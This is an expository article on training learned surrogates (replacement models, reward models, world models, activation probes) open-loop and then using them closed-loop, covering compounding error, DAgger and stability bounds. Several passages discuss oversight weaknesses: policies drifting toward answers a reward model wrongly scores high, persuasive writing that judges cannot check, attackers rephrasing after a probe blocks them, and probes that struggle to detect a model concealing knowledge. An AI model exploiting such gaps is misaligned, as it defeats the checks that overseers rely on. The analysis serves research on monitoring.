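# Open-loop training and closed-loop use of learned surrogates in AI alignment

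## What a surrogate is and three ways its inputs can drift

In machine learning, a surrogate is a learned model that stands in for another system, called its target system, usually because the target is too slow or too opaque to use directly. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, use several kinds of surrogates. They replace parts of a neural network with simpler parts that a person can interpret. They replace human judges with reward models, which score answers automatically. They train and test agents inside world models, which predict what an environment will do next. They also use monitors, small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, so that nobody has to inspect every conversation.

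Developers usually train a surrogate to reproduce a target system's recorded outputs from its recorded inputs. This is open-loop training, because the inputs are already recorded and the surrogate's outputs can't affect them. Developers often then use the surrogate in a closed loop, where its outputs help determine its later inputs. For example, a world model that predicts video frames may use its first predicted frame as input for the second prediction. Any flaw in the first frame is then part of that input, and the recordings contain no frames with such flaws.

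### The network underneath

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions, called the residual stream. Inside a layer, an attention block moves information between token positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by another matrix. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

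Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgements, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions, one for each token given the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$, $c$ that is

$$P(abc)=P(a)\,P(b\mid a)\,P(c\mid ab).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for each token is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. To compare two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

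$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and large when $P$ often produces things that $Q$ considers unlikely. It can measure how far training has moved a model from its starting point, or how far a modified network's predictions lie from the original's.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given state. For a robot, the action is a movement. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the completion is the action, so the policy is the model's distribution over completions.

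### Four surrogates

**Replacement models.** Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wanted to follow the steps by which a language model arrives at an answer. Individual neurons in MLP blocks are poor units for this, since one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. So the group, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce what the MLP blocks do. At layer $\ell$ it takes in the residual stream $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ and computes a vector of features, most of them zero:

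$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The output $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ estimates the MLP block's output at layer $\ell$ and is computed from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. The training data are activations from the original model. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true output, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. Replacing the MLP outputs with these estimates and keeping the attention blocks unchanged produces a replacement model.

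**Reward models.** The input is a question with an answer, and the output is one number. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, the developers started from a 72-billion-parameter language model, put a linear predictor on top of its last hidden layer and fitted it to 82,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ is

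$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}},$$

and training pushes this probability up for the pairs in the data. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Nor does all of the data come from human judges. The developers built some pairs themselves by setting a weaker model's good answer against a stronger model's answer to a slightly off-topic version of the question.

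**World models.** *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a general form in which the model takes a state $\mathbf{s}_t$ and an action $\mathbf{a}_t$ and outputs a distribution over the next state. Training minimises $-\log \hat P(\mathbf{s}_{t+1}\mid \mathbf{s}_t,\mathbf{a}_t)$ over a replay buffer, a store of an agent's past transitions. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes one such model, Ctrl-World, which takes compressed recent video frames and the robot's past and future actions, and generates the next short stretch of video. During training the earlier frames are always real footage, a practice called teacher forcing.

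**Monitors.** In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each prompt, the probe receives one activation vector per token, all from a single layer near the middle of the network. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector and averages these sums over the prompt to produce a score. The training data are prompts labelled harmful or benign, and the loss is a two-class cross-entropy. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before Gemini continues its reply. Probes need little extra compute because Gemini already computes the activations, whereas having a second language model of comparable ability read every conversation could double the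 compute required.

### Training error and error in use

Write $f$ for the surrogate, $f^*$ for the target system and $\ell(f(s),f^*(s))$ for the loss on input $s$. Open-loop training minimises an average over the recorded inputs, whose distribution is $d_{\text{rec}}$:

$$L_{\text{train}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{rec}}}\big[\ell(f(s),f^*(s))\big].$$

The error that matters in closed-loop use is an average over a different distribution:

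$$L_{\text{use}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{f}}\big[\ell(f(s),f^*(s))\big].$$

The formulas differ in one subscript, but $d_f$ depends on $f$, so changing the surrogate also changes the inputs on which its performance matters.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out this pair of averages for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. One average runs over the states that the expert visited, the other over the states that the learner reaches by acting. They point out that nobody can compute the learner's distribution in advance when the system's dynamics are unknown. The only way to sample it is to run the learner. (Ross and his co-authors also speak of a "surrogate loss", meaning a function that training minimises in place of the true cost. That is standard usage and has nothing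 to do with surrogates in the sense used here.)

A held-out test set normally comes from the same recordings as the training data, so it estimates $L_{\text{train}}$ and does not reveal the gap. Suppose a surrogate errs on 1% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If the recordings contain only familiar inputs, the measured error rate is 1%. The true error rate in use is about 6% if one input in ten is unfamiliar.

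*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from self-driving. In recordings of human drivers, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. A car that learns to repeat its previous action scores well on recorded drives, but once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. The right response to each situation is the same as in the recordings. Only the frequency of the situations has changed, and statisticians call this covariate shift. When errors cause the shift, they can compound, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the length of the run.

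### Direct recursion, a loop through a learner, and no loop

A loop exists if replacing a surrogate's outputs with different ones would change its later inputs. Writers on these problems often treat all drift in a surrogate's inputs as one phenomenon, whether or not a loop causes it.

In direct recursion, the inputs change immediately. The next input is $s_{t+1}=g(s_t,f(s_t))$, where $g$ is a fixed rule. When a language model generates text, $g$ appends the new token to the prompt. In Ctrl-World, it adds the generated clip to the history. For the braking car, $g$ includes the physics of the road. Spencer and colleagues therefore separate two channels, one through the environment and one in which the car receives its last action explicitly as an input. Stacked layer surrogates fit the same formula, with $t$ counting layers. A transcoder's output joins the residual stream, the next attention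 block processes it, and the transcoder above receives the result. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder only on activations from the original model, so in the replacement model the transcoder runs on inputs that they call "off-distribution". The number of steps varies widely. Text can run to thousands of tokens, while the transcoder for their small 18-layer model has 17 layers and the recursion stops there.

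A reward model's scores are never part of its own input, but they affect its later inputs by changing the policy that generates them. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch, and this repeats for around 800 steps. The reward model stays fixed throughout, but the distribution of its inputs becomes $d_{\pi_k}$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ updates on the reward model's scores.

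Unlike recursion, where an error can push the next input in any direction, training on a score pushes specifically towards inputs that score high. Some of those score high because the reward model is wrong about them. The developers took the prompts for this stage from the reward model's own training data, which keeps the questions familiar but only partly helps, because the answers can still drift. Because the policy makes a single update per batch, the data are always on-policy, meaning that the model now in training generated them. Lambert notes a looser usage in work on human preferences, where "on-policy" also covers text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

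A surrogate's inputs can also drift without any feedback loop. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to later models built from the same bases. The probes played no part in the development of those later models, but the activations still changed. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, although the probes lost little or no accuracy. Inputs can also drift when the model stays fixed but the traffic changes, for instance when users start sending much longer prompts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a change of data under a fixed model separately from a change of both data and model.

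Changing the target model may cause more than covariate shift. If the new model encodes harmfulness differently, the correct answer for the same activation vector can change. A straightforward remedy is to record the new model's activations and refit the probe. Inside a loop, however, the new recording goes out of date as soon as the refitted surrogate starts to change the input distribution.

### One probe, with and without a loop

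A probe that runs on live traffic creates no feedback loop if its scores are only written to a log file. Replacing every score with zero would not affect the model, its users or its activations. The probe can still become less accurate if the model changes.

The score can also be used in a loss. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, using labels from a stronger model. Some of these probes predict whether a retraction or correction properly deals with a false claim, and the researchers made that prediction part of the reward for training a second copy of Gemma. Changing the scores would change what the second copy learns, and so the text it writes and the inputs the probes receive. The probes' outputs therefore affect their later inputs through the policy, which is the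 second copy, as a reward model's outputs do.

During training, the probes take the frozen copy's activations on the student's text, not the student's own activations, so the student can affect the score only by writing different text. If the probes were attached to the student, weight updates could also change the activations for the same text.

Blocking falls between logging and training. When a high score makes the system refuse, the user may rephrase the request, so the score influences the next input. A persistent attacker is a learner in the loop, even if there is no gradient. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes against such adaptive attacks as well as on fixed sets of prompts.

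### Conflicting uses of "open-loop"

The literature on world models uses these terms with the opposite meanings, following an older convention from control engineering. There, a system is closed-loop if it measures the results of its actions and corrects for them. A world model that runs on its own predictions receives no measurements, so an engineer calls the run open-loop. By the definitions above, the run is closed-loop because the model's outputs become its inputs.

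*CARE-WM* (2026) uses "open-loop" in the engineers' sense. Its "open-loop rollout evaluation" starts from three real frames and feeds the model's predictions back in for up to 30 steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses "open-loop rollout" the same way. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, likewise contrast open-loop prediction with closed-loop operation, in which a robot keeps receiving new measurements.

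Other papers use the terms the other way round. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines open-loop evaluation as predicting from a true history, and closed-loop evaluation as having a policy act on histories the model has generated. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) uses "closed-loop rollout" for feeding a surrogate's output back as its next input, and *Persistent Robot World Models* uses "closed-loop gap" for the difference between training on real frames and running on generated ones. The source of the actions also varies. In Yu and colleagues' test, the actions respond to the predicted states, whereas in *CARE-WM* the actions come from a recording and only the states feed back. Because of these differences, it helps to check what a given paper's model received at its second step.

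"Open-loop" has another meaning in robotics. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, study policies that predict a sequence of actions from the latest camera images and carry out the first several without using new images, for up to a second in some systems. They call this open-loop execution. The policy is still in closed-loop use, because the next images it receives show where its own actions have taken the robot.

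## Compounding error: the argument from imitation learning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a classifier to predict an expert's recorded actions from the recorded states. The classifier is trained open-loop but used closed-loop. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the worst-case bound for this method: its extra loss compared with the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

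### From one mistake to many

Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. The argument runs as follows.

1. In states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$ per step.
2. One wrong action can lead to a state that the expert never visits, so the training data contain no example of it.
3. Low training error guarantees nothing in such a state. The learner may err there, and again at every remaining step.
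4. An error at step $t$ can therefore cost $T-t+1$ steps instead of one, and the total can grow as $\varepsilon T^2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, illustrates this with a driving game. A person steers around a track while a linear model learns to predict the steering angle from the screen image. The learned controller soon drives off the road. A slightly wrong turn moves the car off-centre, and the images there look different from most of the training images, so the next turn is likely to be worse. The usual explanations for a failed model don't fit, because a linear model is adequate for the task, its error on held-out images is close to its training error, and a very large training set doesn't fix the problem.

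The compounding-error argument assumes that a learner performs as badly as possible in unfamiliar states. A learner may do better, so the argument gives an upper bound on its error rather than a forecast.

### Deriving the bound

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert at step $t$, in the states the expert visits at that step. The training error $\varepsilon$ is the average of these $T$ numbers. Until its first error, the learner takes exactly the expert's actions and so meets the expert's states. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on there are $T-t+1$ steps, counting the current one, and each adds at most 1 to the cost. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of the learner's policy $\pi$ and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's,

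$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10 lost steps. If the error rate is the same at every step and no recovery is possible, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\approx 4.9 .$$

If each error affects only the step on which it occurs, the expected loss is $T\varepsilon = 0.1$. The gap between 4.9 and 10 comes from when the errors occur. An average error rate of 0.001 could also come from a 10% error rate on the first step and no errors afterwards. A learner with that pattern loses all 100 steps one time in ten, so it loses 10 on average.

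The same calculation for other task lengths, still with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, gives these expected numbers of lost steps:

| Steps $T$ | Each error costs one step | No recovery | Bound, capped at $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

Losses grow quadratically only while $T\varepsilon$ is small. Once the task is much longer than $1/\varepsilon$ steps, a learner that can't recover has almost certainly erred early and loses nearly everything, so its losses can only grow in proportion to $T$. Bagnell adds that $T$ in the bound is best understood as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can have effects. If every mistake stops having effects within ten steps, a run of 10,000 steps loses about 100 at most, far fewer than 9,001.

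### A game that reaches the quadratic rate

*Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Vodrahalli, 2017), describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. Each round shows a picture of a 0 or a 1. In the first round, the correct button is the pictured number. In every later round, the correct button is the pictured number if the previous correct answer was 0, and the other number if it was 1.

The learner trains on an expert's perfect record, so the previous answer in its input is always correct. Suppose it learns the rule but slips with probability $\varepsilon$. In use, its input contains its own previous answer. After one slip, applying the rule faithfully gives the wrong button every time, until a second slip happens to put the learner back on track. The expected number of wrong answers is

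$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 ,$$

a formula that Ross and colleagues credit to a 2006 workshop contribution by Kääriäinen on sequence prediction. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$ it gives about 4.7, and for small $\varepsilon$ it grows in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$. The learner's inputs in this game never look unusual, since they are always a picture and a 0 or 1. A check for strange inputs would find nothing wrong.

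Quadratic growth is harder to find in standard tests. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts from 25 recorded runs on each of seven common control benchmarks, and in nearly every case the clone scored within the expert's margin of error. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the clone averaged 5,349 points and the expert 5,496. The widest relative gap was on the four-legged Ant, where the clone averaged 3,353 and the expert 4,186, with large variation in both scores. They explain that a sufficiently flexible network can represent these experts exactly, so training can push $\varepsilon$ close to zero and $T^2\varepsilon$ stays small. They consider the benchmarks too easy to reveal the compounding that engineers encounter in real robots and cars.

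### DAgger

If the problem is that the training data lack the states the learner reaches, an obvious remedy is to collect data in those states. When $T$ is small and fixed, forward training, another algorithm from Ross and Bagnell, can do this one step at a time. The first policy learns from the expert's first decisions. That policy then takes the first step, the expert takes over, and a second policy learns from what the expert does next. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states that it will meet in use. A long drive, however, would require thousands of separate policies.

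DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, trains a single policy instead:

1. Record the expert doing the task and fit a policy to the recording.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states. Record the answers without carrying them out, so that the learner stays in control.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, refit the policy and return to step 2.
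5. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert can optionally act at a random fraction of the steps in early rounds, when the learner's policy is still poor and would spend much of its time in states that a better policy never reaches.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues collected one lap of data per round, about 1,000 examples. With behaviour cloning, more laps from the expert did not improve the policy, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of training, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to escape. DAgger added the stuck positions to the training set, and its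 policies learned to get free.

The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, which involved reading a word letter by letter, using the previous predicted letter as a clue to the next. Reading each letter alone gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter always supplied raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that the learner's own predictions make up only a small part of the input in this task.

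### The no-regret reduction

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a choice in each round before they see the loss function for that round. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that DAgger runs in round $i$, and define that round's loss function as the average error on the states $\pi_i$ reaches:

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

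A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. If $\gamma_N$ is the average shortfall after $N$ rounds, then $\gamma_N$ tends to zero. Refitting to all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. In the simplest version, where the expert never takes control after the first round, and leaving out a small correction for that round,

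$$\min_i\,\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because the smallest of $N$ numbers can't exceed their average, and the second is the definition of regret. The left side is an error in use because it measures a policy on the states that policy reaches. DAgger therefore produces at least one policy, not necessarily the last one, whose error in use is close to $\varepsilon_N$.

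A low error rate in use still has to become a low total cost. Imagine that the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single expert action with a learner action. If the two agree, nothing changes. If they disagree, the cost rises by the difference between taking action $a$ and taking the expert's action, with the expert in charge afterwards. Let $u$ be the largest value this difference can take:

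$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*)\le u ,$$

where $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert to the end. Adding up all $T$ replacements shows that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ on its own states costs at most $uT\varepsilon$ more than the expert. For DAgger, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, this becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

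where the last term doesn't grow with $T$.

The constant $u$ measures how much one wrong action adds to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can bring a car back to its lane within five steps, $u$ is about 5. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the main term of the bound is then 0.5. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't recover in the remaining steps, so $u$ can be as large as 100, which makes the main term 10, the same as for cloning. In Super Tux Kart, a fall is recoverable because the game puts the kart back in the centre of the track.

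The value of $u$ also depends on what counts as a cost. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. So even if the bound on a surrogate's number of disagreements is small, a single disagreement can still ruin the task.

The $\varepsilon_N$ in DAgger's bound and the $\varepsilon$ in the cloning bound are different quantities, so comparing $uT$ with $T^2$ can mislead. For $\varepsilon_N$ to be small, a single policy must match the expert in all the situations the successive policies encountered, including those caused by the early policies' mistakes. A simple model might have enough capacity to copy an expert's smooth laps but not the rest. As Bagnell states the guarantee, either the fitting problem becomes too hard to solve with low error or one of the policies performs well. He notes that the formal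 results cover learners such as linear predictors and kernel methods. For other learners, the support is empirical.

### When asking the expert helps

Ross and Bagnell's lower-bound example shows that a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ can lose on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$ steps, but it doesn't show that a sensible learner would have that error rate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning matches the expert perfectly on this example after a single recorded run. They asked how well any algorithm can do after $N$ recorded runs in an environment with $|\mathcal S|$ states, rather than assuming an error rate.

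Their answer is that every algorithm has some environment in which its expected loss is at least of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,T^2}{N},$$

and that for a deterministic expert, cloning never does worse than this order. The lower bound still holds if the learner can act in the environment for $N$ runs and ask the expert about each state it visits. In the worst case, then, DAgger has no advantage over cloning.

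A later paper on the same problem, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), explains where the square comes from. At each step the learner has a chance of about $|\mathcal S|/N$ of reaching a state for which it never saw the expert's action. If a wrong guess there is irreversible, the chance of having already failed by step $t$ is about $|\mathcal S|t/N$. Every step after a failure adds 1 to the total loss, so summing these chances over $T$ steps gives $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$. Letting the learner query the expert doesn't remove the problem, because it can ask only about states it visits during the $N$ runs, and some remain unvisited. The expert's advice doesn't help after a failure, because the expert couldn't recover either.

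Real drivers do get back onto the road. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds the assumption that a single wrong action increases the total loss by at most $u$. A learner that queries the expert can then reduce its loss to order $u|\mathcal S|T/N$, up to logarithmic factors, while one limited to recordings still has a worst-case loss of order $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$. For $T=100$ and $u=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner with recordings may need 100 times as many runs to reach the same loss.

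Their proof for learning from recordings keeps the bad state but adds one action that leads out of it. The expert never enters that state, so no recording shows which action leads out, and with at least $T$ actions to choose from, guessing takes too long. A learner that can query the expert needs to enter the state only once to ask for the right action. Recoverability therefore helps a cloned policy little unless the recordings also include examples of recovery.

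When mistakes are irreversible, access to an expert still leaves the learner little room for error. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that if one wrong action can lead to a loss on the order of $T$ steps, an error rate of $\kappa$ on a single state can lead to a loss on the order of $\kappa T^2$, even if the expert answers every question. Reducing that loss to order $\kappa T$ would require the error rate on that state to shrink in proportion to $1/T$. In theory, though, querying the expert need not require more data than cloning. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves this without recoverability for a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole runs.

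Recoverability is still a design criterion in current work. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes a method in which a separate policy explores uncertain but task-relevant states, so that a world model learns the dynamics a robot needs to recover.

### Can the target system be queried?

DAgger assumes that an expert can be asked about any state the learner reaches and will give a meaningful answer. Both conditions can fail with a human expert. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that people who label actions without controlling the vehicle lose direct feedback, which is likely to make their labels worse. In their method, the expert takes over whenever the loss from the learner's intended action would exceed a set threshold. They also warn that recoverability often fails in safety-critical tasks.

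Other resources can partly substitute for asking the expert. Spencer and colleagues consider a case in which the expert's recordings include every state the learner will reach, and the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Cloning then loses at most $CuT\varepsilon$. A simulator can reduce this loss further by providing estimates of which states the learner visits most, so that training can give more weight to the expert's examples of them. Reweighting cannot supply the expert's actions in states that the recordings lack. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that knowing the environment's dynamics exactly lowers the worst-case growth of the loss from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$, which for $T=100$ means from 10,000 to 1,000, before constants.

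For the surrogates used in alignment, the target system is often something other than a person, and the answers differ.

An original network layer is the easiest target to query because it is a function that accepts any vector of the right length. A researcher can feed it the altered activations that a replacement model produces and record the output, with no human labeling. The number of layers is also small and fixed, which makes even forward training practical. The layer's output is always well defined, but it may be unhelpful as a training target. The layer was never trained on such inputs, and copying it faithfully might carry an earlier error forward when a different output would cancel it.

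For a reward model, developers query human judges. They can sample new answers from the policy during training, pay people to compare them, and refit the reward model. This is similar to DAgger, except that every round takes time and money. People can compare most pairs of readable answers, but they may prefer the worse one when an answer is too technical for them to check or when the policy has learned to write persuasively.

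A world model's target is the environment itself, which can't provide a correct output for every input. Engineers can run a robot's policy in the real world and record what happens in the states it reaches. But the world model also receives its own predicted frames as input, and some of these show impossible scenes, such as a cup halfway through a table. Nobody can set up that scene and film what happens next, so there is no correct next frame. A simulator can be easier to reset than a real robot, but it too can start only from states it can represent.

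A monitor approximates direct inspection of the model's behaviour. A person or a stronger language model can read a new conversation and label it, however the monitored model's activations have changed. This works for a harmful request, which is visible in the text. It works less well for a property such as whether the model is concealing what it knows, because two conversations can read the same even if the model is concealing something in only one of them.

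## When errors shrink, stay level or grow exponentially

The bounds for behaviour cloning count each action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. Many surrogates instead produce numbers, such as a layer's activations or the pixels of a video frame, which are nearly always slightly wrong. Their total error depends on whether later steps shrink or enlarge these small errors.

### A recursion with one multiplier

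Let $E_t$ be the size of the deviation after $t$ steps, starting from zero. Each step multiplies the existing deviation by $a$ and adds a new error $e$:

$$E_{t+1}=aE_t+e .$$

The solution is $E_t=e\,(1-a^t)/(1-a)$, or simply $te$ when $a=1$.

| Steps | $a=0.9$ | $a=1$ | $a=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5$e$ | 10$e$ | 15.9$e$ |
| 50 | 9.9$e$ | 50$e$ | 1,164$e$ |
| 100 | 10.0$e$ | 100$e$ | 137,796$e$ |

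With $a=0.9$ the deviation settles at $10e$, because at that size each step removes a tenth of it, which is $e$, and adds a new error of $e$. With $a=1$ every error persists at its original size. With $a=1.1$ errors grow at each step, so the first ten account for 62% of the deviation after 50 steps.

Better one-step accuracy does little to offset a multiplier above 1. At $a=1.1$, halving $e$ delays any given deviation by about seven steps. After 50 steps, a surrogate with $e=0.01$ in a loop with $a=0.9$ is off by 0.1, while one with $e=0.001$ in a loop with $a=1.1$ is off by 1.16. A held-out test on recorded inputs measures $e$ and gives no information about $a$.

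Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strict version of this idea. Take two runs of the same system with states $x_t$, $x'_t$ and inputs $u_t$, $u'_t$. The system is stable if there are constants $C\ge 1$ and $\rho<1$ such that always

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

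If $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the runs start from the same state, and their inputs differ by $e$ at every step, then the right side never exceeds $10e$, as in the first column of the table.

The multiplier depends on the surrogate as well as its surroundings. A driver who steers back towards the lane after drifting produces a small $a$. A learned policy that steers back too weakly, or so hard that it overshoots, can produce a large $a$ on the same road. If the learned policy and the true system together satisfy the definition, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost in use is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the policy's total error on the expert's states, where $L$ limits how quickly the policy's action changes with the state. But recordings of the expert may not show whether this condition holds.

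### When the learner can match its target exactly

A learner that rarely deviates at all has less need of stability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with log loss, the cross-entropy that language models train on, applied here to the expert's actions. Their main guarantee rests on these assumptions:

1. The expert is deterministic, and the set $\Pi$ of policies available to the learner includes the expert's.
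2. $\Pi$ is finite. For the bound to be free of the horizon, $\log|\Pi|$ must also not grow with the length of the run, which is usually reasonable if the policy uses the same weights at every step.
3. The total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$.
4. The learner finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest log loss on $n$ independent expert runs.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

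$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number of steps $T$ does not appear in the bound, which is $0.14R$ for a million policies, 1,000 runs and $\delta=0.05$. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, $R=1$ at any length. If every step can earn 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, rather than to $T^2$ as in the older analysis.

The proof is about whole runs. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. A run loses at most $R$ if they disagree and nothing otherwise. The older argument uses only the average error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, so it has to allow for each error falling in a different run, in which case up to a share $T\varepsilon$ of runs would contain an error. Log loss summed over a run is $-\log$ of the probability that the learner assigns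 to the expert's whole sequence of actions, and minimising it limits the share of runs that contain any error.

If the policy has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, so the quadratic rate returns when every step can earn a reward. In this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the rate is unavoidable when mistakes are not recoverable, and querying the expert can help. With shared parameters, however, Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm beats order $T/n$ for every class of policies, even if it can query the expert and mistakes are recoverable. Experts that act at random are harder to copy. The shortfall then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and with rewards at every step the number of runs needed can again grow as $T^2$.

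In the experiments, each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, so the first assumption held by design. With rewards rescaled to remove the effect of length, longer runs didn't increase the learner's shortfall on Walker2d or the Atari game Beamrider. The shortfall did grow with length on a text task that required closing brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences needed a more complex expert network, so $\log|\Pi|$ could not stay constant.

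### Exponential growth in a stable system

This guarantee depends on exact agreement, which almost never happens when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function on the interval $[0, 1]$, with slope at most 1, from $n$ noiseless samples. The typical error can be as small as $1/n$, yet the probability of predicting a new value exactly is zero.

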